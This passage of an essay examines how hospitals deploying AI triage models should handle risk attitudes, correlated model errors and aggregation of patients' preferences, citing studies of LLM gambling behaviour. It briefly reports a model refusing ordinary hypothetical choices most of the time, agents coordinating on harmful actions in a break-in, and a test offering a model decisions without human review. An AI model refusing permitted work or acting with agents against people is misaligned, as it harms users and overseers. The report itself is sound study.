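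Thoma doesn't choose between the framings. She observes that designers normally build AI agents to maximise the expected value of a numerical objective, which makes the agents risk-neutral about whatever that objective measures. In her view, these designers tacitly adopt the high-level framing, usually without arguing for it.

A hospital is hard to place in either group. Thoma classes local authorities that use health decision systems as low-level agents, but a hospital with 10,000 triage messages a year controls enough cases for her high-level reasoning to apply. A rural clinic choosing a model for a few dozen emergencies has much less reason to rely on the average.

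### Models A and B over many cases

Thoma assumes that the results of different cases are independent. The table shows how much this assumption affects the probability that model B's average falls below A's 70, which happens whenever B fails in more than one case in seven. It compares fully independent failures with a version in which there is a 5% chance of a shared fault that makes every case fail. In that version, B fails independently in 5.26% of cases when there is no shared fault, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%.

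| Number of cases | Independent failures | 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 7% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 5% |
| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 5% |

If failures are independent, a hospital that handles 1,000 cases can be almost certain that B will do better on average, but with the shared fault, the risk remains at least 5% however many cases it handles.

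The shared fault also makes the hospital's risk attitude matter again. Over a large number of cases, B's average would be 76.3 without the fault and 10 with it. A risk-neutral hospital would still choose B, because B's overall average remains 73. A cautious hospital with r(p) = p² would score B at 10 + 0.95² × 66.3 = 69.85, just below A. Another that used Buchak's weights, 5/3 on the worse half of outcomes and 1/3 on the better half, would score B at 70.8, just above A. Thoma's argument can't resolve the disagreement between these two hospitals, because repetition has not removed the risk they weigh differently.

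Not knowing B's true failure rate has the same effect as a shared fault. Suppose the hospital thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The expected rate is still 10%, but if the true rate is 15%, B will average 69.5 in the long run, slightly worse than A. The hospital faces a 50% chance of this outcome, and using B on more patients won't reduce that chance.

### Whether AI models fail together

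Copies of one model often make the same mistakes when given the same input. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) describes a test in which vision-language models had to follow coloured paths through pictures. Each model tended to fail on the same pictures across three runs. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence of eight colours 42% to 74% of the time.

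Asking the same model again therefore adds little information. On one benchmark, according to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

None of this shows that a model will fail on many different patients at once. A model can reliably mishandle one unusual message and do well on the next thousand. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) has the test closest to Thoma's assumption, which looked for links between a model's errors on different questions. It found no detectable links in twelve sets of runs in which every answer had its own random seed. It found strong links in three other sets, in which all the questions in a pass shared either a seed or a set of worked examples placed before each question.

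That supports the averaging argument, with two reservations. First, the method could miss weak links. For one small model, it would have detected a shared factor with a correlation of 0.05 only 47% of the time. Second, deployers commonly do put the same instructions before every user's message, so a badly worded instruction in a triage assistant could affect thousands of patients, much like the shared fault in the table.

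Similar messages also cause shared failures. If a new illness with unfamiliar symptoms reaches a town, hundreds of patients may describe it similarly, and a model that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge most. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when models made rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation almost vanished after each question's average error was removed, because the copies erred together on questions that were hard for all of them.

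A regulator may not be able to restore independence just by having hospitals use different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random guessing among the wrong options would produce 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests the problem may grow as models improve.

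Later tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

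Pairwise correlations may understate the risk that all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended problems in mathematics, coding and science, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, they almost never all failed together.

Choosing models from different families helps somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, against 9.8% when they came from the same family, and this small advantage reversed under another method of reading the models' judgments. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated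 Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports more success from selecting models whose responses to unrelated prompts differed in structure. Groups of five chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

Most of these tests used exam-style questions, which each model answered alone. Agents that communicate may fail together for other reasons. Tieman and Markou mention the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful actions and few refused. A designer who had assumed each agent's conduct was independent of the others' would have badly underestimated the chance of hundreds misbehaving at once.

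### Who benefits from a good average

Even if failures are independent and the hospital knows their rate, a patient can object that the hospital's average outcome is not hers. When an assistant makes 1,000 small purchases for one person, the good ones can make up for the bad ones. In triage, the 1,000 cases belong to 1,000 people, so good advice to one patient can't make up for bad advice to another.

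Expected utility also ignores how a risk is spread among people. Thoma gives the example of an unpleasant task that one of two people must do. Under the theory, assigning it to one of them outright is as good as tossing a coin, although the coin seems fairer. She sets this problem aside to concentrate on risk aversion, but it matters for Model B. A hospital that looks only at the average will be indifferent between a model that gives every patient a 10% chance of failure and one that always fails the same tenth of patients. Since models tend to repeat their mistakes on the same inputs, a patient whose way of writing leads the model to make errors may face far more than a 10% risk, and asking again may not help her.

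A defender of risk neutrality can reply that caution also harms people. If the rescue centre always chooses Accident 1, about 50 more people die over 100 rescues than if it always chooses Accident 2, and nobody will compensate any of them. This reply is strong in Thoma's cases because everyone who loses out suffers the same loss, death, and more people suffer it under the cautious rule.

The case for risk neutrality is weaker for Models A and B, because under B each unlucky patient loses 60 points while each of the others gains only 10. If the points were money, the lucky patients could give two-thirds of their gains to the unlucky ones, and nobody would be worse off than under Model A. A travel company can do something like this by refunding customers whose flights its assistant got wrong. But patients who got good advice can't give any of their health to a patient whose heart attack the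 model missed.

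## Whether the risk attitudes of many people can be combined

A hospital usually buys one triage model for thousands of people whose risk attitudes differ. It can defer to one person by applying her risk function, but to defer to everyone it needs a rule for combining their attitudes. It seems obvious that under such a rule, the hospital should choose Model A over Model B if everyone affected prefers A. Economists call this principle ex ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means that it concerns what people prefer before anyone knows how things will turn out. Thoma observes in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that anyone who believes in deferring to a single person's risk attitude seems committed to this principle.

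People sometimes share a preference only because they disagree about what is likely to happen. Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, imagines two people sharing the washing-up. Under one arrangement, Jocelyn washes up if it rains and Kit does if it doesn't. The other arrangement reverses this. If Jocelyn expects rain and Kit expects a dry day, both prefer the second arrangement. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, therefore restricts ex ante Pareto to people who share the same evidence and probabilities, know what is good for them, and have rational and reasonable preferences. In that form, he finds the principle "very hard to resist".

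### Two orders of work

A hospital can combine people's results in two ways. It can score a model for each person, using that person's own risk function, and then add up the scores. Or it can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply one risk function to the totals.

Under expected utility, both methods give the same answer, provided everyone uses the same probabilities. If pₛ is the probability of outcome s and uᵢ(s) is person i's welfare in it, then

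Σᵢ Σₛ pₛuᵢ(s) = Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ uᵢ(s)

because the order of addition doesn't matter. The economist John Harsanyi went further in 1955, in a paper that, according to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, took time to find recognition. He argued that if individuals and society all follow expected utility, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must rank policies by adding up individual utilities. The agreement doesn't extend to a society that also values equality. As Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, points out, such a society has to give up either ex ante Pareto or part of expected utility theory.

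Under risk-weighted expected utility, the two methods can rank options differently even when both simply add up welfare. In an example from Mogensen, Afryea and Beom-seok both have the risk function r(p) = p². They can each have a welfare of 5, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Total welfare is 10 without the toss and 11 with it, however the coin lands, so adding up welfare first favours the toss. But each of them values a half chance of 11 at only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75, so scoring each person first gives a total of 5.5 with the toss and 10 without it.

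The same disagreement can arise with models A and B. Each patient with r(p) = p² prefers A, but B will almost certainly give the higher total over 1,000 independent cases.

Concern for equality might explain why the coin toss seems wrong, since the toss always leaves one person with nothing, but Mogensen's main example rules out that explanation.

### Two models that swap two users' results

Mogensen's example gives each of two people one of the Allais choices. It uses money, but the scores of Models D to G work just as well. Suppose that Models H and J each serve both Afryea and Beom-seok, and that the results depend on which of 100 equally likely situations arises, such as the spread of a particular illness.

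| Model and user | 89 situations | 10 situations | 1 situation | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, Afryea | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| H, Beom-seok | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| J, Afryea | 70 | 100 | 0 | 68.9 |
| J, Beom-seok | 0 | 70 | 70 | 0.85 |

Afryea is choosing between the results of D and E, and Beom-seok between those of G and F. With r(p) = p², both prefer H. But H and J produce the same pair of scores in every situation. In 89 situations, each user gets the same score from H as from J, and in the other 11, switching models swaps the two users' scores. Total welfare across the three columns is 70, 170 and 70 with either model. Applying r(p) = p² to those totals gives 70 + 0.1² × 100 = 71 for both models.

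Ex ante Pareto therefore requires the hospital to choose H, but a hospital that judges only by outcomes has no reason to prefer it. Mogensen derives the second claim by assuming that outcomes with the same number of people at the same welfare levels are equally good, and that one option can't be better than another that does at least as well in every situation. He concludes that anyone who strictly prefers H must care about something besides how good the outcomes are. Consequentialists can't strictly prefer H, because they think that only the value of outcomes matters morally.

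Mogensen thinks the reasons for respecting people's risk attitudes clearly favour H. Those reasons concern what a decision-maker could justify to each person, and a hospital that chose J could not justify its choice to two users who both wanted H.

Richard Pettigrew disagrees. He proposed combining people's risk functions into a weighted average and applying it to total welfare. He thinks a decision-maker must justify the choice of risk function to the people affected, but not the final decision. Moral theory may already settle how to value outcomes, leaving only the risk function open. Mogensen replies that this gives the hospital a poor defence. It could tell Afryea and Beom-seok that J maximises total welfare according to the risk function they share. But H does too, and both models would do so under any risk function, so the two people's attitudes would have had no effect on the decision.

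### Blessenohl's result

People's attitudes can also conflict with judging by outcomes when they disagree about risk. According to Pietro Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), the philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued that someone choosing for people with different risk attitudes must sometimes pick either an option that everyone disprefers or one that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative. Three premises are enough to produce this dilemma:

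- Ex ante Pareto: if everyone prefers one option beforehand, choose it.
- Statewise dominance: if one option is sure to have a better outcome than another, choose it.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference to the value of an outcome which person has which level of welfare.

Models A and B show how the proof works. Suppose one user is cautious, with r(p) = p², and another is risk-neutral. Model B has a 10% chance of a fault that would affect whoever uses it. The hospital can give each user the model they prefer, or swap the models and add one point to each user's result.

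| User and model | No fault (90%) | Fault (10%) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched: cautious user, A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Matched: risk-neutral user, B | 80 | 10 | 73 |
| Swapped: cautious user, B | 81 | 11 | 67.7 |
| Swapped: risk-neutral user, A | 71 | 71 | 71 |

Both users prefer the matched arrangement, so ex ante Pareto requires it. But swapping produces scores of 81 and 71 instead of 80 and 70 if there is no fault, and 71 and 11 instead of 70 and 10 if there is one. By anonymity, the swapped outcome is better in both cases, so statewise dominance requires the hospital to swap.

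The extra point could be any amount below 3. A similar case exists for any two people with different risk attitudes, because some gamble will be worth more to one than to the other. The hospital can then offer a guaranteed result between those two values, which only one of them will prefer to the gamble.

The problem arises even when failures are independent rather than caused by a shared fault. With 10,000 cautious users and 10,000 risk-neutral ones, about 9,000 people will score 80, 1,000 will score 10 and 10,000 will score 70, whichever group gets Model B. If each group starts with the model it prefers, swapping the models and adding a point to everyone's score would almost certainly produce a better set of results, but every user would object.

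The usual reasons for overriding a unanimous preference don't apply here, because the users agree about the probabilities and swapping the models doesn't change the gap between the better-off and worse-off user.

### Which premise to give up

*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel, 2020) shows that any theory that permits the common Allais choices conflicts with the other premises, even if everyone has the same risk function, as Afryea and Beom-seok do. Nebel criticizes Buchak's argument that society should give extra weight to people who are worse off, because a cautious person would want this if she didn't know who she would be.

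One of his examples shows what can happen when a society applies this weighting within each outcome and then applies the same caution between outcomes. The worse result gets three-quarters of the weight at both steps. Two people, Cat and Dan, face two equally likely states:

| Policy | State 1: Cat, Dan | State 2: Cat, Dan | Value to Cat | Value to Dan | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
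| First | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 | 32 |
| Second | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39 | 29 | 31.5 |

Cat and Dan both prefer the second policy whatever their risk attitudes, because it gives each of them at least as good a chance of reaching any level of welfare. Society prefers the first because its weighted average is 32 in both states, whereas the second policy's is 29 or 39, depending on the state. Nebel describes this as aversion to a risk that society faces but no individual does. A hospital could make the same mistake by giving priority to its worst-served patients and then worrying about how much that weighted score varies from year to year.

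Nebel doesn't give up ex ante Pareto or statewise dominance. He counts the conflict between them against Buchak's argument.

Bradley weakens ex ante Pareto so that concern for equality can't be a reason to reject it. His version applies only if the two options contain the same set of welfare levels in every state, or if everyone is equally well off in every state. Even so, he proves that no gamble can be better for one person than for another, and that neither individuals' good nor society's can follow the pattern of the Allais choices. People's preferences may still differ, but an impartial evaluator who accepts his conditions can't treat them as the measure of what is good for each person.

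Defenders of expected utility can welcome this result. They give up the idea that an evaluator should allow for risk attitudes their theory rules out. The hospital would then use one ranking of gambles for everybody. That ranking wouldn't have to be risk-neutral, since the hospital could still apply the same curved utility function to every patient.

Giving up statewise dominance has some appeal because a coin toss could then count as fairer than an outright assignment, as in Thoma's example of the unpleasant task. But Bradley notes that the main rivals to expected utility theory, including Buchak's, also depend on dominance.

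A consequentialist can comfortably give up ex ante Pareto, but doing so is much harder for anyone who wanted to defer to people. Bradley thinks the principle is well supported when two options differ only in who gets what, and that a critic would have to argue that the harm of facing an unwelcome risk doesn't matter morally.

Cibinel instead rejects the assumption that welfare is all that matters to an outcome's value. He compares two policies that affect two people. The first is certain to leave both at 5. The second will leave one at 10 and the other at 0, and each person is equally likely to be the one at 10. If both people are risk-seeking, the second policy is better by ex ante Pareto, so an outcome of 10 and 0 must be better than one of 5 and 5. If both are risk-averse, it must be worse. Since the welfare levels are the same in both cases, Cibinel concludes that something else affects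 the value of the outcomes. His earlier article uses people's complaints to escape Blessenohl's dilemma. That approach also fits Models A and B, since a cautious user who scores 10 with a model she would have refused has a complaint that a risk-neutral user wouldn't have.

Cibinel proves that this approach also has a drawback. Views that reject welfare as the only standard either fail to respect the value of welfare in some other way or give some people's welfare priority because of their risk attitudes, even when nothing is uncertain. For instance, a hospital might have to treat a bold patient before an equally ill cautious one. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) finds a similar conflict between being rational, respecting people's preferences and ignoring their risk attitudes when nothing is uncertain.

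There is a simpler solution if exposure to risk is itself unpleasant. The hospital should count the cautious user's worry about Model B as part of her welfare. If that worry lowers her welfare by more than 2 points, the matched arrangement has the higher total whether or not the fault occurs. But Bradley points out that if welfare already includes every harm that uncertainty causes, there is little reason to add a separate risk function.

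Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat, whom Thoma cites, argue that a decision-maker must sometimes apply a single risk-neutral or risk-averse attitude to everyone instead of deferring to people's different attitudes. Otherwise she will violate either ex ante Pareto or the principle that she should choose an option certain to bring more welfare, more equally shared. They accept that a duty to defer to known attitudes could outweigh their argument.

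### Five users and three models

None of these responses determines which model a hospital should buy. Suppose the hospital has five users, each with a risk function of the form r(p) = pᵏ. Two are risk-neutral (k = 1), and the other three have k values of 1.2, 2 and 2.5. All five face the same probabilities of good and bad results with any given model.

| User's k | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
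|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two users) | 70 | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| 2 | 70 | 66.7 | 69.1 |
| 2.5 | 70 | 63.8 | 68.5 |
| Average of all five | 70 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

**The average attitude.** In *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), Tobey Scharding objects that other contractualist limits on public risk ignore how people's risk preferences differ, so some people could reasonably reject them. Scharding would instead set the limit by the population's average risk preference. Here, averaging the five risk functions gives the scores in the bottom row, so the hospital would choose A, although three of the five users prefer B.

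The result can also depend on whether the hospital averages users' exponents or their risk functions. If seven of ten users were risk-neutral and three had an exponent of 2.56, the average exponent would be 1.468, which favours A, but the average of their risk functions would favour B, by 70.1 to 70. Users also have a reason to exaggerate. If the two risk-neutral users in the group of five claimed an exponent of 0.8, B's average would rise to 70.2 and the hospital would choose B.

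**The most cautious attitude.** The user with an exponent of 2.5 prefers A, so this rule selects A. It protects the person who minds the risk most, but lets her decide for any number of others. If she shared the service with 999 risk-neutral users, each of them would lose 3 points by their own reckoning to spare her a loss of 6.2. Pettigrew's proposal, which gives cautious people extra weight in the average, would reduce the loss to the others without letting her attitude alone decide.

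If the five people vote, B wins three to two. Nobody gains by misreporting their preference in a vote between two models, but the result doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. The three who prefer B gain a total of 7.7 points when it is chosen over A, while the other two lose a total of 9.5.

The result also depends on the voting method. If each user voted against the model they liked least, A would get three votes against it, B two and C none, so C would win even though all five users rank it second. The most that any user would lose by not getting their favourite is also smallest with C, at 2.4 points, compared with 3 for A and 6.2 for B.

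**Separate models.** The hospital could give B to the three bolder users and A to the two cautious ones. Everyone would prefer this to C, but the hospital would have to run two systems and find out who wants which. It would also face Blessenohl's dilemma, because matching users to models can mean passing up an arrangement that is sure to produce better results. A hospital that applied the average attitude to everyone would have no reason to match users to models, and would swap their models for one extra point each.

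Users could choose freely among models that stay within a limit on harm to third parties. Suppose one in 50 failures by any model delays an ambulance for someone else, and the hospital allows at most one such delay per 1,000 uses. B fails in 10% of cases and so causes two delays per 1,000 uses, which rules it out. C causes 0.4 and A causes none, so both are allowed. The three bolder users would then choose C, which none of them would choose if B were available.

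This rule stops users from accepting risks on behalf of strangers, but the hospital still has to set the limit. It might base the limit on the third parties' average attitude, their most cautious reasonable attitude, or a vote, so the same disagreement would arise among the third parties. A fixed limit can also be wasteful, because it would exclude a model that caused 1.1 delays per 1,000 uses even if its users benefited enormously.

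When everyone must use the same model and faces the same chances, the average attitude, the most cautious attitude and the vote all select the model that every user prefers, if there is one, provided the hospital applies the chosen attitude to each user's prospects. Applying it to the hospital's yearly total instead could favour B even if every user preferred A.

### When the choice affects who exists

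Mogensen raises a further problem for deference. A person's risk-weighted expected welfare depends on her welfare in every possible outcome. If she doesn't exist in some outcomes, she has no welfare in them, so we can't calculate her risk-weighted expected welfare or add it to everyone else's.

Some philosophers assign a welfare of zero to people who don't exist. Mogensen finds this incredible, since he thinks a non-existent person can't have a level of welfare, just as they can't have a height. Another solution is to score each possible population separately, assuming it exists, and then apply the risk function to those scores. But this can count an extra happy person as a loss. In an example that Mogensen credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, there are three equally likely states, and everyone has r(p) = p². A third person, Csaba, already exists in two of the states. If he is also given a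 life worth living in the remaining state, and nothing else changes, the option's score falls from 6.67 to 4.56. The score drops because two of the states now contain the same population, so the method applies the risk function to them together before applying it again to the whole option.

Mogensen thinks it is reasonable to apply deference only to people who are certain to exist, and to judge effects on everyone else by other moral principles. He objects that deference would then give little guidance about the distant future, where almost everyone's existence depends on what people do now. A hospital choosing a triage model for the next few years can accept that restriction because nearly all the patients and bystanders it needs to consider are already alive, but a fertility clinic using a model to select embryos could not, because the selection affects who will exist.

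## Whether a model can be found or trained to fit a chosen risk attitude

Once a hospital has settled whose risk attitude should count, it still needs a model that fits that attitude. Models A, B and C differ in how often and how badly they fail. An AI agent that acts for people can also be risky in the gambles it chooses. An agent that orders blood for a hospital might place every order without error and still keep so little in stock that one bad night leaves the surgeons short. Another might keep plenty in stock but occasionally order the wrong type. Making an agent more accurate would not make it keep more blood in stock, or vice versa. Researchers have measured and trained both kinds of riskiness, usually in separate studies.

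### Nine models and a coin flip

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the fullest measurement of how models gamble. The researchers repeatedly offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens have no value outside the game. A model's switch point is the sure amount at which it is equally likely to choose either option. The lower the switch point, the more the model gives up on average to avoid the gamble.

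The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but Mikaelson and colleagues treat a switch point of about 9.5 as neutral, probably because the sure amounts are whole numbers. A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens. If it takes the sure amount at 10, where the two options tie, it appears to switch at 9.5.

The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. When the model chose for a person, it had to estimate what that person would prefer. Under the deferential view, a human decision-maker must do the same.

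| Model | Switch point for itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

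Five of the nine models are more cautious for a person than for themselves, and Kimi K3 shows the largest difference. Llama 4 Maverick's switch point of 10.44 may reflect risk neutrality rather than a taste for risk, because a risk-neutral model that gambled whenever the options tied would switch at about 10.5. The other four models choose much the same way whoever receives the tokens. They may assume people are risk-neutral or ignore the recipient. Either way, they are a poor fit for the many people who were risk-averse in Holt and Laury's lottery experiments.

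Even the cautious models are only mildly cautious. For a gamble between 20 tokens and nothing, a chooser with r(p) = p² would switch at 5 tokens, and one at Buchak's suggested limit would switch at about 3.3. Opus 5 switches at 7.98 tokens, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.33, and Kimi K3 switches at 7.76, which corresponds to about 1.37. Both exponents are below 1.46, above which a chooser prefers Model A to Model B. If these two models applied the same risk attitude to patients' results as to tokens, they would still choose Model B.

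Some models became more cautious when the tokens had consequences. When each token was worth $10 to a person, Gemini 3.8 Flash's switch point fell by a further 0.67 tokens and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.25. Opus 5's hardly changed, as the model was already cautious when choosing for people. In other versions, the tokens gave an AI more computing power or determined how strongly its later answers would be steered towards helpfulness. Only GPT-5.6 Sol responded to none of these consequences.

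### Why newer models are closer to neutral

OpenAI's full-size models have moved steadily towards risk neutrality. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. In every family except GLM, the newer model chose the option with the higher average more often.

The evidence mostly suggests that older models could do the arithmetic when they chose against the higher average. The researchers had two other AI models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 such choices. For most of the older models, the reasoning included the average in at least 93% of these cases, and the figure was seldom wrong. The models then gave more weight to some detail of the story. Newer models engage with the story less. Among replies that chose the higher average, the share that ignored the scenario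 rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

A model that maximises the number its deployer gives it is risk-neutral about that number, which may not measure what people care about. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to minimise patients' total waiting time. The agent may treat a patient's two-hundredth minute of waiting as no worse than the first, although the hospital would consider it worse. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro generally did not account for the declining value of extra money or other goods.

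### When the same model gambles differently

A hospital that tries out an agent on small decisions could be misled about how it will handle large ones. The researchers offered six models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times a given average, and raised the average from $10 to $10 million. Four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose.

| Model | Average given up at $10 | Average given up at $10 million |
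|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would take about $7.6 million for certain over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. If a risk function of the form r(p) = pᵏ describes its choices, the exponent k rises from about 1.3 to about 1.9, passing the value that separates preferring Model B from preferring Model A. Its choices may reflect the fact that most people would value the first $5 million more than the next, rather than greater risk aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations.

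They also put the gambles into realistic stories. In one, a manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fund that returns a steady 5.5% a year and one that is equally likely to return 12% or 2%. This story made Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly cautious. In a version with a sure return of 6%, Opus 5 calculated that the riskier fund had the higher average but rejected it, explaining that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. Even a risk-neutral manager could make that judgment about how bad the outcomes are.

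Another story offered the model the right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or an even chance of making 80 or 10 that way. Opus 5 took the 14 and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. If a model doesn't want the prize, its refusal to gamble for it reveals nothing about its attitude to risk. The researchers warn that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the example shows how easily a tester can mistake different values for caution.

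A hospital would also want a model's attitude to stay the same when only the wording of a question changes. Opus 5 was the least stable of four frontier models in this respect, according to Mikaelson and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as the most stable. Its switch point varied over repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with 0.034 or less for the other three. The switch point also moved by 1.459 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, which is more than the gap between its choices for itself and for a person.

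Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, often declined to choose, which isn't the same as choosing cautiously. It refused 69% of the time when a person would receive the tokens. On the question about its own independence, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure amount came first. Opus 5 had never refused the same prompts.

For anyone worried about rare disasters, the test's most important limitation is that it uses only even odds, as the researchers acknowledge. Choices about coin flips reveal a risk function at only one point, r(0.5). A chooser with r(p) = p² values an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 5 tokens, and so does a chooser who gives half the weight to the average and half to the worst possible result. These two would answer every question about coin flips identically, but the first prefers Model C, scoring it at 69.1 and Model B at 66.7, while the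 second prefers Model B, scoring it at 41.5 and Model C at 35.3. The choices were also hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues note that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

### Whether an attitude carries over between tasks

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to real work in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through hidden crosswinds, assigned urgency levels to simulated patients and divided money among investments. In each task, participants also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how boldly each participant acted at a given level of perceived danger, so that a model would not count as bold just because it underestimated the danger.

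Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in triage and investment. The rankings agree perfectly only without Grok 4, which the researchers decided to exclude after seeing the results. With it included, the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the other two drops to 0.33. Grok 4 was also erratic in triage. When it perceived similar danger, it gave its most common urgency level only 66% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time.

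These rankings measure something broader than risk attitude. A risk-neutral model may assign more urgent levels than another only because it treats missed emergencies as worse than the other does. The ranking may still help a hospital predict which of two models will act more cautiously in a new setting. But it won't show how cautious either will be, and the stakes experiment suggests that a model's caution can change a good deal.

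Sun and colleagues also found that the models clustered in a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. Most of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were also close together. A hospital looking for a ready-made agent to suit an unusually cautious patient would probably not find one, and might need an adjustable model instead.

### A risk level as an input

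Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They build a second model that scores responses according to human preferences, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on average. A risk-averse version instead raises the expected shortfall, which is the average score of the worst share α of responses to each prompt. Until recently, a developer had to fix α before training and train a separate model for each value of α.

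Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes the risk level α as an input. They added five small sets of parameters, about 1% of the model's size, and a small network that mixes them in proportions that depend on α. During training, each prompt came with a risk level of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the model learned to improve the corresponding share of its worst responses. The researchers then tested it at levels in between, which were not used in training.

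The table shows results from two of their three tests. One scored responses for harmlessness and the other scored film reviews for positive sentiment. Higher scores are better in both.

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained only for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
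| Trained only for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model almost matches a set of separately trained ones. On harmlessness, so does the model trained only for the worst 10% of responses, even when the score covers the worst 80%. A developer who cared only about harm could therefore train only for the worst 10%, because the extra caution barely lowers the score. The film reviews do show a trade-off, with the most cautious model scoring 0.79 on the worst 80% and the adjustable one scoring 0.90. But the review scores varied by about 0.2 between training runs, so the size of that trade-off is uncertain.

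These figures come from a model with 70 million parameters, which is small by current standards, although Liu and colleagues also tested models with 2.8 billion and 8 billion. The scores come mainly from other AI models, which can be wrong about what is harmful. α controls how bad the model's worst responses are, and a low α doesn't necessarily mean the model would also take the safer option if it had to invest someone's savings.

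### Training against a weighted tail

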